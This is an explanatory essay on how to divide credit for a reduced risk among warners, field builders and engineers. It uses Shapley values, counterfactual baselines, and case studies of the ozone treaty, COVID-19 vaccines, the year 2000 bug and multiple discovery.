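# Assigning credit for a reduced risk among those who warned, those who built the field and those who engineered the fix

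## What credit for reducing a risk means

Assigning credit for a reduced risk means working out how much of the reduction each contributor accounts for. Prize committees face this problem, as do donors who want to know what their money did and historians who want to explain why an expected disaster never came. Philosophers of causation, game theorists and political scientists have worked on parts of it without agreeing on an answer. Averted harm is harder to credit than most achievements because an epidemic that never spread, for example, leaves nothing to look at. The management researchers Repenning and Sterman (2001) made this complaint in the title of a paper on improving work processes in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

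### Three kinds of work

*Problem framing* means identifying a danger and stating it so that others can act on it. It includes the first public warnings, such as the one the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland gave in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would deplete the ozone layer. *Field building* means recruiting, funding, training and organising people to work on the danger, as a small circle did when it founded the first AI safety organisations and drew researchers into them. *Engineering* means developing and deploying the technical remedy, as companies did when they designed, tested and manufactured the COVID-19 vaccines.

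One person may do more than one of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky did both framing and field building, since he wrote early warnings about advanced AI and co-founded one of the first organisations to work on the problem. Someone could rate one contribution highly and the other poorly.

The kinds of work also depend on each other. A warning reduces no risk until somebody acts on it, and a field builder needs a problem to recruit people for. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes a case in which four parties together save a person who would die if any one of them were missing. The philosopher Peter Singer popularises the cause, the charity evaluator GiveWell does the research, the Against Malaria Foundation does the saving, and a donor pays $5,000.

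Credit for work of this sort is hard to divide. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the quantities of mortar and brick makes no sense. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and he concluded that nobody can put numbers on the separate causes of a single event when those causes interact. We can still ask what would have happened without each man. There would be no wall in either case, so this test credits each man with the whole wall, and the credits add up to two walls. Dividing the credit for one wall requires a rule, which measurement cannot supply.

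### Four meanings of credit

"Credit" can mean causal contribution, praise, reward, or evidence about whom to support next, and a person can have a lot of one kind of credit and little of another.

*Causal contribution* is the difference that someone's work made to the outcome, whatever the person knew or intended. That difference can be hard to measure when many people contributed. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Any one voter could have switched sides without changing the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that no voter helped to cause it. Halpern therefore counts how many other votes would have to change before a given voter became decisive. Here the number is five, which on his measure gives each voter a degree of responsibility of one sixth. Had the vote been 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning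 side would have been decisive and had full responsibility. These degrees are not shares of the credit, since in the 6–5 vote they add up to six rather than one.

Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in amounts at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use their own paper as a test case in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. Suppose that author A had the guiding idea and did almost no other work, B put in most of the hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. Baron and colleagues think the question of who contributed more is incomplete until we specify more of what, such as time, words or ideas. They also think no single measure serves every purpose, since the co-authors may owe A the most gratitude and still think that A, having done so little, should do the rewriting. A, B and C roughly correspond to a warner, a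 field builder and an engineer, although a field builder's hours are often harder to replace than B's.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, answer that people grade causes all the time and do so consistently. In experiments on a team cooking contest in which one high score was enough to win, participants rated each of three high scorers as less of a cause than a lone high scorer. They also argue that several measures can coexist and still be useful. The two sides disagree less about averted harm than they seem to, because Baron and colleagues accept that one can ask how much of a measurable effect somebody caused, as when several polluters each add their own quantity of poison to a lake. But a warner and an engineer don't each contribute a separate quantity of the reduction in risk, so dividing the credit between them raises the same problem as Lewontin's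 mortar mixer.

*Praise* is a response to a person, and it depends on what the person knew and was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He may not deserve blame for it. Similarly, a company that drops a harmful chemical only because a cheaper one has come along could contribute a lot to reducing a risk, but nobody would owe it thanks.

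In an example from Halpern, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. Only the man with live bullets causes the death, but Halpern measures blame by the responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what he knows, so each marksman's blame is one tenth. Similarly, suppose ten equally careful laboratories each test one of ten compounds, knowing that exactly one will work but not which. The laboratory with the working compound makes the whole causal contribution, but by the same reasoning all ten deserve equal praise. Extending the argument from blame to praise calls for some caution, because philosophers have written far more about blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that the two are symmetrical.

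*Reward* is what people give, such as money, votes or a medal. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing, although by the paper's estimate a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority preferred prevention to relief and favoured candidates who pursued it, even if it meant higher taxes. Both findings can be right, because one concerns election results and the other concerns what people want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short suggest that voters may hear less about prevention, since relief follows an event that is already in the news. If so, someone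 who prevents a harm can go unrewarded even though nobody has judged the work unimportant.

Some prizes try to make up for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* gives $50,000 each to people who received little recognition at the time. In 2021 it went to three people for helping to protect the ozone layer, and in 2022 to eight for discovering and popularising nuclear winter, the prospect that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. Because every winner receives the same amount, the payments don't measure how much each person contributed. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) spread its AI Impact Awards over advocates, civil society entrepreneurs, industry experts and policymakers.

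Rewards also affect what people do next. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that this was their only purpose, and that a reward should serve as an incentive, not as repayment for past acts. If he was right, the best reward need not match anyone's fair share. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove that fair credit and good incentives can conflict. Suppose a programmer can either take a colleague's finished library and deliver something valuable to which she has added nothing, or write everything from scratch and deliver something nearly worthless. Under any rule that satisfies their fairness conditions, she earns credit only for the nearly worthless program, so if she wants credit, she will write that one. The case is deliberately extreme, but a field builder choosing between strengthening someone else's organisation and starting a weaker one under his own name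 faces a milder form of the same conflict.

A funder wants *evidence about whom to back next*, which is a forecast. Past contribution is sometimes only weak evidence for it. The laboratory with the lucky compound is no better than the other nine, and a person who was right about one danger may have no second warning to give. The opposite mistake is to dismiss work that turned out to be unnecessary. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on how charities count their impact, discusses the Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, which all won their first approvals in December 2020. Each looks nearly dispensable in hindsight because the other two were available. But nobody knew beforehand which would succeed, as one reader pointed out in the discussion under the essay, so backing all three could still have been right.

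### A warner, a field builder and an engineering team

An invented case makes the problem of dividing credit precise. A warner F, a field builder B and an engineering team E together avert 90 units of harm, where a unit might be a thousand lives or a billion dollars of damage. Each row of the table shows what would happen if only the people in the left column did their work and nobody stepped in for the others.

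| Who does their work | Harm averted | What the row means |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, F alone, B alone, or F and B | 0 | Without a remedy, neither a warning nor a well-organised field averts anything. |
| E alone | 10 | The engineers hit on a partial remedy, with no warning to direct them and no field to draw on. |
| E and B | 20 | The engineers have more colleagues and money, but nobody has stated the danger clearly and much of the effort misses it. |
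| E and F | 40 | The engineers know what to fix, but they are too few to do it thoroughly. |
| F, B and E | 90 | A clear warning, a staffed field and a working remedy come together. |

E alone averts 10 units. Adding F averts 30 more, and adding B instead of F averts 10 more. These amounts add up to 50. The other 40 units are averted only when all three do their work, so none of the three can claim any part of those 40 as theirs alone.

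What share of the 90 should each of the three get? The engineers can correctly say that the figure would have been 0 without them, F that it would have been 20 without the warning, and B that it would have been 40 without a field. An equal split of 30 each is simple, but whoever proposes it has to explain why B, who adds 10 units to the engineers' work, should get as much as F, who adds 30.

### Terms for dividing it

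Any answer needs a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with the actual outcome. The baseline for the figure of 90 is a world in which none of the three acted. A *coalition value* is the risk reduction that a given subset of the contributors would have achieved without the rest. The middle column of the table lists these values.

A contributor's *but-for credit* is the actual outcome minus the outcome that would have followed if that contributor had been absent and everyone else had responded as they would have. Those responses matter because other people often fill a gap. *Replaceability* is how likely, how soon and how well someone else would have done the same work. If a second warner would have spoken up two years after F, then F's but-for credit is the harm averted by having the warning two years earlier. This is *speed-up credit*, the but-for credit for bringing forward something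 that would have happened anyway. The table assumes that nobody would have stood in for an absent contributor, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is rarely true of real cases.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a contributor's added value averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Sempere imagines a government that builds vaccination clinics and a charity that sends parents reminders. Neither gets anyone vaccinated alone, so whichever comes second seems to have done everything. Averaging over both orders removes this advantage of coming last.

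Some orders make little historical sense, however, because it is hard to recruit people to work on a danger that nobody has named. A *precedence constraint* counts only the joining orders in which one particular contribution comes before another. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such constraints into the calculation for cases like reused training data, where the contributors are not interchangeable. The "priority" in its title refers to weights that an analyst assigns to contributors. Here, *priority* has its older scientific meaning, the convention that credit goes to whoever published a finding first. A judge who follows this convention needs a publication date for F's warning but doesn't need the numbers in the table.

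## Measuring how much risk was reduced

In the invented case, the warner, the field builder and the engineers had exactly 90 units of averted harm to divide. In real cases, someone has to estimate the averted harm by subtracting the harm that occurred from the harm that would have occurred otherwise. The estimate depends on which harm we count, over what period, and what we suppose would have happened otherwise.

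### Outcome, period and baseline

Protecting the ozone layer affected a chain of outcomes, and an analyst can measure the reduction in risk at any of them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that Molina and Rowland warned about, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, and more ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer, some of it fatal. Most people care about the deaths, but each further step towards them adds assumptions. To get from ultraviolet light to cancer, for instance, modellers usually assume that people would spend as much time in the sun as before, even if they burned faster.

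For a disaster that can happen at most once, risk reduction has to be measured as a change in probability. If a group lowers the chance of the disaster from 10% to 6%, it has removed four percentage points of risk whether or not the disaster later happens, so nobody can check that figure by waiting to see if it does.

The period measured matters because a remedy often prevents harm that would have occurred decades later. Skin cancer can appear long after the exposure that caused it, so a short period misses most of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer. Measuring over a long period requires forecasts of what would happen without that protection.

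Most of the disagreement is about the baseline. A frozen baseline holds conditions as they stood at some date, a trend baseline lets past growth continue, and an adaptive baseline lets people react once the harm shows. Suppose a pollutant kills 100 people a year and the toll is growing by 3% a year. Twenty years after a treaty comes into force, the toll is 60. Against the frozen baseline of 100, the treaty saves 40 lives in that year. Under the trend baseline, the toll would have reached 181, so the treaty saves 121. But even without a treaty, governments might have become alarmed after ten years and brought the toll down to 90 by year twenty. Against that adaptive baseline, the treaty saves 30.

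Comparing risk before and after a fix doesn't show how much the fix reduced it, because other things change too. In *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013) calculate that ageing alone will double the incidence of skin cancer in Europe and the United States by 2100. Anyone who compared cancer rates over time might conclude that protecting the ozone layer had failed. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore assume the same ageing population when they compare the world with and without the protocol.

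### The ozone layer without a treaty

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, restricted CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. Atmospheric scientists have since simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody restricted them. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) modelled the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds from 1974 to 2065, with production of these substances growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. At noon in a northern midsummer, fair skin would by then burn in about five minutes instead of fifteen. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed fairly stable until the early 2050s, then collapsed within about six years because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the ozone hole over Antarctica.

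These percentages slightly overstate what the treaty prevented, since some ozone is missing even with the treaty in force. Newman and colleagues also simulated the future with the treaty and a world with chlorine fixed at its 1960 level. The harm prevented is the difference between the world avoided and the treaty future. Comparing the treaty future with the fixed-chlorine world shows how much harm occurred despite the treaty.

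Society might not have let CFC production grow until 2065. At 3% a year, production reaches about four times its 1974 level by 2020 and nearly fifteen times by 2065, even though that rate is well below the 12–17% annual growth seen before 1974. Newman and colleagues say that nobody can predict how high concentrations would have gone, and they offer the simulation as a range of levels for readers to choose from, not as a forecast. Ozone in their model falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine, so someone who thinks growth would have stopped at a certain level can look up the ozone loss at that level.

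*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) calls it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing like this until mid-century without some policy response. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in the mid-1980s helped bring about the treaty, and it is hard to believe that governments that reacted to that damage would have ignored much worse. But they reacted to a hole that chemists could explain. In the world that Newman and colleagues simulated, nobody gave the early warning, and an explanation might have come later.

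Chipperfield and colleagues estimated only how much the treaty had already achieved by 2013. They assumed that production would otherwise have grown by 3% a year from 1987, and they used the actual weather in their model. Without the treaty, ozone over the northern middle latitudes would have been 5–10% lower in 2010 than it was. The Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013. In the cold spring of 2011, ozone over parts of the Arctic would have dropped to about half of what satellites measured, opening a deep hole there too. Sunburning ultraviolet light would have been 8–12% stronger in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and more than 14% stronger in Britain.

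These benefits are far smaller than the ones simulated for 2065, but they are harder to dispute because they assume 26 years of continued growth rather than 91. A sceptic could still say that governments would have acted by 1995. Acting that late would still have done harm, since most of the main substances stay in the air for decades. With the treaty, chlorine near the ground peaked in 1993, yet scientists expect the Antarctic hole to last until about 2050. If governments had waited for an Arctic hole in 2011, the same slow recovery would have begun much later and from a higher peak. On an adaptive baseline, the treaty's benefit is avoiding that delay, which makes it a case of speed-up credit.

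The two simulations also start at different points, one in 1974 without the chemists' warning and the other in 1987 without the treaty, so only the first estimate of reduced risk includes whatever the warning achieved on its own.

The total also depends on which outcomes it includes. CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* (Neale, Hylander and colleagues, 2025) reports newer simulations in which continued emissions add 2.3 °C to the average global temperature over this century. Including climate effects makes the total much larger, but much of it is then a benefit that the negotiators of an ozone treaty were not mainly seeking. Their aims don't change their causal contribution, though they might affect how much praise the negotiators deserve.

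### Skin cancers avoided

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would prevent about 280 million cases of skin cancer in Americans. A 2021 study raised this to 443 million, as Hosansky (2021) reports in *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*. Both estimates cover people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100 and compare the amended treaty with no treaty, so the difference of 163 million comes from the modelling.

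The model works in five steps: emissions, ozone, ultraviolet light at the ground, people's exposure to it, and the resulting disease. A revision at any step changes the total. Between the agency's two estimates, cataracts avoided rose from about 45 million to 63 million, or 40%, and skin cancer deaths avoided rose from about 1.6 million to 2.3 million, or 44%. Skin cancer cases avoided rose by 58%. Cataracts and skin cancers share every step but the last, so most of the increase probably came from revisions to the shared steps, and some from a change in how the model converts exposure into skin cancer cases. This inference from the totals is uncertain because a given increase in ultraviolet light does not raise each disease by the same proportion.

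Julia Lee-Taylor, a co-author of the 2021 study, says that without the treaty ultraviolet light would have tripled by 2080. Beyond that point, she says, the health calculations "start to break down" because nobody has seen such conditions. People born late in the century would spend most of their lives under those conditions, so the 443 million figure depends heavily on the unchecked growth that Chipperfield and colleagues find unlikely.

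van Dijk and colleagues avoided those decades. They compared two frozen atmospheres, one with the chlorine level of about 2000 and one with the level projected for about 2030 without a treaty. They found that by 2030 the treaty prevents two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14% of the yearly total. This does not contradict the 443 million, which adds up the lifetimes of everyone born in one country over 210 years. Quoted side by side without their periods, though, the two numbers look like a wild disagreement.

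Researchers can also use a baseline to separate the effects of different agreements. In a 1996 study cited by van Dijk and colleagues, Slaper and others projected skin cancer incidence among white-skinned people in Europe and the United States. Incidence would quadruple by 2100 with no treaty and double under the treaty as first signed, but under the stricter Copenhagen amendments of 1992 it would peak at 10% above normal around 2060. On those figures, the original treaty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in 2100, but the 2021 study attributes more than half of the health benefits to the later amendments. The choice of model can therefore change how credit is divided as well as the total benefit.

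### Deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines

The highest and lowest well-known estimates of the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines differ by a factor of about eight. The highest comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate how readily the virus was spreading at each point. They then reran each epidemic with the same course of transmission but no vaccines. When fitted to officially reported deaths, the model gives 14.4 million deaths averted between December 2020 and December 2021. When fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, it gives 19.8 million averted out of the 31.4 million that the model projects without vaccines.

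The choice between those two death counts matters most where few deaths are officially recorded. In low-income countries, it changes the estimate from about 20,000 deaths averted to about 180,000. The published uncertainty range for the higher global total, 19.1 to 20.4 million, excludes the team's own lower total because it covers only the uncertainty within one version of the model.

The simulation without vaccines holds transmission to its real course. Some countries reopened in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated, so they reopen in the simulation too, and people go on mixing even as deaths mount. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict how governments and the public would have responded, and they report the largest benefits in countries that vaccinated widely and relaxed their restrictions.

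On an adaptive baseline, people without vaccines would have stayed at home more and fewer would have died, so the vaccines would get credit for saving fewer lives but also for sparing people the extra months of restrictions. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same simulations and estimates a return of $60 to $809 per dollar spent. It keeps the assumption of unchanged behaviour, so it leaves out any gain from lifting lockdowns.

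The low estimate, by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), is 2.5 million deaths averted, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. HealthDay reports that about 90% of the lives saved were of people aged 60 and over. Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied the number of people vaccinated by their chance of infection, their risk of dying if infected, and the protection the vaccine gave them, rather than simulating an epidemic.

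The difference in period cannot explain the gap, because the lower estimate covers four years and the higher one covers only one. The indirect benefit of slowing the virus's spread cannot explain it either. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people, which is six times the lower estimate.

Much of the gap depends on how many people would have caught the virus and how deadly it was. The countries in the larger study have about 6.3 billion inhabitants. If everyone had caught the virus exactly once that year, it would have had to kill 0.5% of them to cause 31.4 million deaths. In 2021, Ioannidis estimated the average fatality rate worldwide at about 0.15%. At that rate, infecting everyone once would cause about 9.5 million deaths, less than half the number that Watson and colleagues estimate the vaccines prevented.

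The lower fatality rate, 0.15%, is hard to reconcile with the number of excess deaths. Watson and colleagues count about 18 million up to December 2021, which at that rate would require 12 billion infections, more than one for every person on Earth. Either the virus was deadlier than that or many of the excess deaths had other causes, a possibility that Watson and colleagues allow for. The estimate of 2.5 million lives saved also looks low beside a third estimate, reported in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, which covers only 141 countries and those eight months. The estimate of 19.8 million looks high because it assumes unchanged behaviour. The true figure for the first year probably lies between 2.5 million and 19.8 million, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate.

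Estimates for a single country also disagree. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used hospital admissions, vaccine uptake and vaccine effectiveness to estimate that vaccines averted 235,000 deaths among American adults up to September 2021, CIDRAP reports. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated that vaccines had averted 1.1 million deaths by the end of that November, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccines averted 10.3 million hospitalizations*. Two more months of vaccination cannot explain most of this nearly fivefold difference.

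This uncertainty carries over to each share of the credit given to the scientists, funders and manufacturers who made the vaccines possible, so a tenth of the credit could mean 250,000 lives or two million.

### The year 2000 bug

Nobody seriously doubts that ozone depletion and COVID-19 were real dangers, but the year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900, and engineers feared failures in banking, power supply and transport. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Little went wrong when the date arrived, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the threat had been exaggerated.

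The obvious test is to look at places that did less. Italy, Russia and South Korea made much smaller efforts than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet had no obvious wave of failures. Many small businesses in the high-spending countries also did little and were unharmed. The economist John Quiggin, a critic of the programme, took this as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary.

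The comparison is evidence against the direst forecasts, which implied that unprepared countries would be in serious trouble within days. It also suggests that the last billions spent in the most cautious countries achieved little. But it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared. Italian banks and small American firms used software that large suppliers had already repaired for all their customers, and countries that started late could borrow tools and lists of known faults from those that started early. Some low spenders also relied less on computers. At best, the comparison estimates the but-for effect of one country's spending, given what everyone else spent. The coalition value of the whole effort could be far larger.

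The evidence that the faults existed is more direct. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks on test systems forward and watched some of them fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff took months to notice. But a count of faults does not measure the disaster averted, because organisations would not have left broken systems alone. Quiggin thought many of them could have waited and repaired whatever broke. On that adaptive baseline, the benefit of the early repairs was avoiding the disruption between each failure and its later repair. That disruption might have lasted an afternoon for a payroll program, and much longer for a fault that nobody noticed at first, like the one in Sheffield.

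## Estimating what would have happened without each contributor

Modellers estimated what the ozone treaty achieved by simulating a world without it. To estimate one contributor's but-for credit, we instead remove only that contributor and work out how everyone else would have responded. This is hard because those responses never happened, so there is no record of them.

### Removing one contributor

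An evaluator should first specify what "without" a contributor means. For F, the warner in the invented case, it could mean that she never became a scientist, that she spent that year on another problem, or that she published her finding but never spoke about it in public. If she had never become a scientist, somebody else would have held her post and might have made the same finding. If she had published and kept quiet, anyone who read the paper could have raised the alarm. The right meaning depends on what the credit is for. A committee that gives a prize for a paper should imagine the world without that paper, whereas a biographer should imagine it without F or anything she did later. The same choice arises when imagining a history without the early advocates of AI safety, since some of them both wrote warnings and founded organisations.

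The evaluator then lists the people who might have done the work instead. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) grades rival inventors by how far they got, from describing a mechanism that could plausibly work, to seriously trying to build it, to succeeding or nearly succeeding. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day. His patent shows that the idea was available two decades before Bell Labs built a transistor, but not that anyone else was about to build one.

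Rivals must also have worked independently to count as evidence that a contribution would have been made anyway. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. Without Goodyear, Hancock might not have developed his process.

For each plausible substitute, the evaluator estimates how much later the work would have been finished and how much worse it would have been. A substitute also leaves other work undone. If a second chemist would have dropped a study of lead pollution to issue F's warning, then F's work allowed that study to continue. That benefit counts toward F's total effect on the world, but not toward her credit for reducing this risk. Since nobody knows the delay exactly, the evaluator finally assigns probabilities to several possible histories, including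 one in which no substitute appears.

### The speed-up calculation

Suppose a team builds a remedy that averts *b* units of harm a year, and that without the team, someone else would have built an equally good one *d* years later. The team's speed-up credit is then *b* × *d*, the harm averted in those *d* years. If a remedy averts 4 units a year and arrives 5 years early, its makers get 20 units of credit, even if it goes on averting harm for a century.

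But a substitute might never have come. Let *p* be the chance that none would have appeared within *T* years, where *T* is the horizon, the period over which we count the benefit. If none had appeared, the team would get credit for all *T* years. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives

expected credit = (1 − *p*)*bd* + *pbT*.

With *b* = 4, *d* = 5, *T* = 40 and *p* = 0.1, the case where a substitute appears adds 0.9 × 4 × 5 = 18 units to the expected credit, and the case where none appears adds 0.1 × 4 × 40 = 16. The total is 34 units, and almost half of it comes from the second case, which has only a one-in-ten chance.

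An evaluator who assumed that a substitute was certain to succeed would have put the credit at 20. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 brings the credit to 48, and adding four years to the delay would have about the same effect. Evidence about the delay is much easier to find, however, because a rival who came close leaves drafts, patents and prototypes. There is less evidence for estimating *p*, which is the chance that no such rival existed or that every rival would have failed.

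The credit also depends on the horizon, falling from 34 to 26 if *T* is 20 instead of 40. An evaluator should end the horizon when the harm would have stopped for some other reason, such as the dangerous product going out of use, rather than choose *T* for convenience.

The lower quality of a substitute's remedy can matter more than its delay. If the remedy would have averted only 3 units a year instead of 4, the world would have lost 20 units during the delay and one unit in each of the remaining 35 years. The credit in that history rises from 20 to 55, unless someone would have improved the remedy along the way. The formula also treats every year alike. If a harm is growing or hard to reverse, like the build-up of CFCs, a five-year delay can do more than five times the harm of the first year.

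### Evidence from independent discoveries

The oldest evidence on how likely a substitute was to appear comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions with more than one independent inventor. They concluded from it that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260 cases. He concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

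Merton (1963) qualified this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointing out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. A discovery may be nearly certain when twenty capable people are looking for it but quite uncertain when only two are. A funder who avoids duplication by paying for only one project could therefore make the discovery "anything but inevitable". So a contributor's replaceability depends partly on how crowded the field was, and a field builder who brings in more people makes each of them easier to replace.

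Matt Clancy identifies a more basic weakness of the lists in *How common is independent discovery?* They show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody listed the ideas that only one person had. Estimating the rate requires something closer to a census, such as the shared database where structural biologists normally deposit each protein structure they work out before publishing it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, someone else would finish first on about 2.5% of projects. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a much lower rate for inventions, about 0.02%.

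Clancy then asks what would have happened if the discoverer had given up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which he thinks could be nearer the truth for important work, it falls to 12%. The yearly chance also has a large effect on the speed-up calculation. If a substitute has a constant yearly chance *h* of appearing, the expected delay within a horizon of *T* years is (1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*)/*h* years. Over 40 years, that is about 10 years at a yearly chance of 10% and about 25 years at 2.5%. The credit for a remedy that averts 4 units a year would be 39 units in the first case and 102 in the second. The yearly chance may not be constant, since it could rise as surrounding knowledge fills in or fall as a field moves on to other questions.

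There is good evidence that important ideas attract more rivals. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Potter studied about 190 major inventions from a published timeline covering 1800 to 1970, so he did not choose them for having several inventors. For 105 (55%), he found that more than one person had described the invention or tried to make it. For 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. The 38% figure is more useful for judging whether someone else could have replaced the inventor, because a person who only described an invention would not have supplied it.

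In studies of scientific papers, the answer also depends heavily on what counts as the same discovery. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to find pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way. They checked the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations and found that 64 were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, however, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, which doesn't show that anyone else would have made the discovery. Only the other 34 had an independent counterpart. One of the clearest cases is the J/psi meson, which two teams announced on the same day in November 1974, so the discovery would have come almost as soon if either team had been absent.

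Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million articles and used a looser standard. They counted breakthroughs as the same discovery if they replaced the same earlier paper in later researchers' citations. By this standard, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Alan Turing's machine are one discovery, because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results. But only Turing had described a machine, which would have mattered to someone who wanted to build a computer. Li and colleagues also treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of the double helix alongside James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so removing her would probably have slowed them down too.

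Duplication may have become more common recently. *More of the same?* (2026) compares samples of papers with work from the preceding five years and finds 139 pairs from 2025 that share essentially the same idea, more than five times the yearly average for 2015–2020. But the later authors could have read the earlier papers, so a matching pair does not necessarily mean that the idea was discovered twice independently.

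Even a complete census of discoveries would leave out ideas that nobody had. Clancy reviews two periods that offer a partial check, because rival powers stopped exchanging research and scientists on each side had to manage without the other. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans barely worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. But it is far from clear that opening the border greatly improved American mathematics, perhaps because both sides already had the most important results.

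Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Experts are not good at spotting these ideas in advance. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and how far later research departed from the work that preceded each paper. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions that people valued only later and still contains many multiples. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate these inventions from the rest. An early warning about an unnoticed danger resembles Clancy's neglected ideas more than a race for a known prize, which is a reason to give *p* a higher value for the first person to state a danger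 than for the engineers who later compete to fix it.

### Leading the parade

In *Leading The Parade*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth draws a harsher conclusion from multiple discoveries, that fame is a terrible guide to but-for credit. He compares famous scientists to the person with the baton at the head of a marching band, who seems to direct the march, although the band would continue along its route if he turned down a side street. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently at around the same time, so Wentworth thinks neither made much difference to when the world got it, yet both are among the most famous mathematicians in history.

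Wentworth's example of a scientist who did make a difference is Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the groundwork about twenty years earlier, and Wentworth knows of no new instrument, data or demand that made the theory easier to find in 1948 than in 1928. If the ingredients had been available for two decades and nobody else had combined them, the next person might have taken decades more. When a discovery follows soon after a new instrument, he takes this as a sign that someone else would soon have made it. An evaluator can apply this test even when no rival is on record, but must know which ingredients the work needed.

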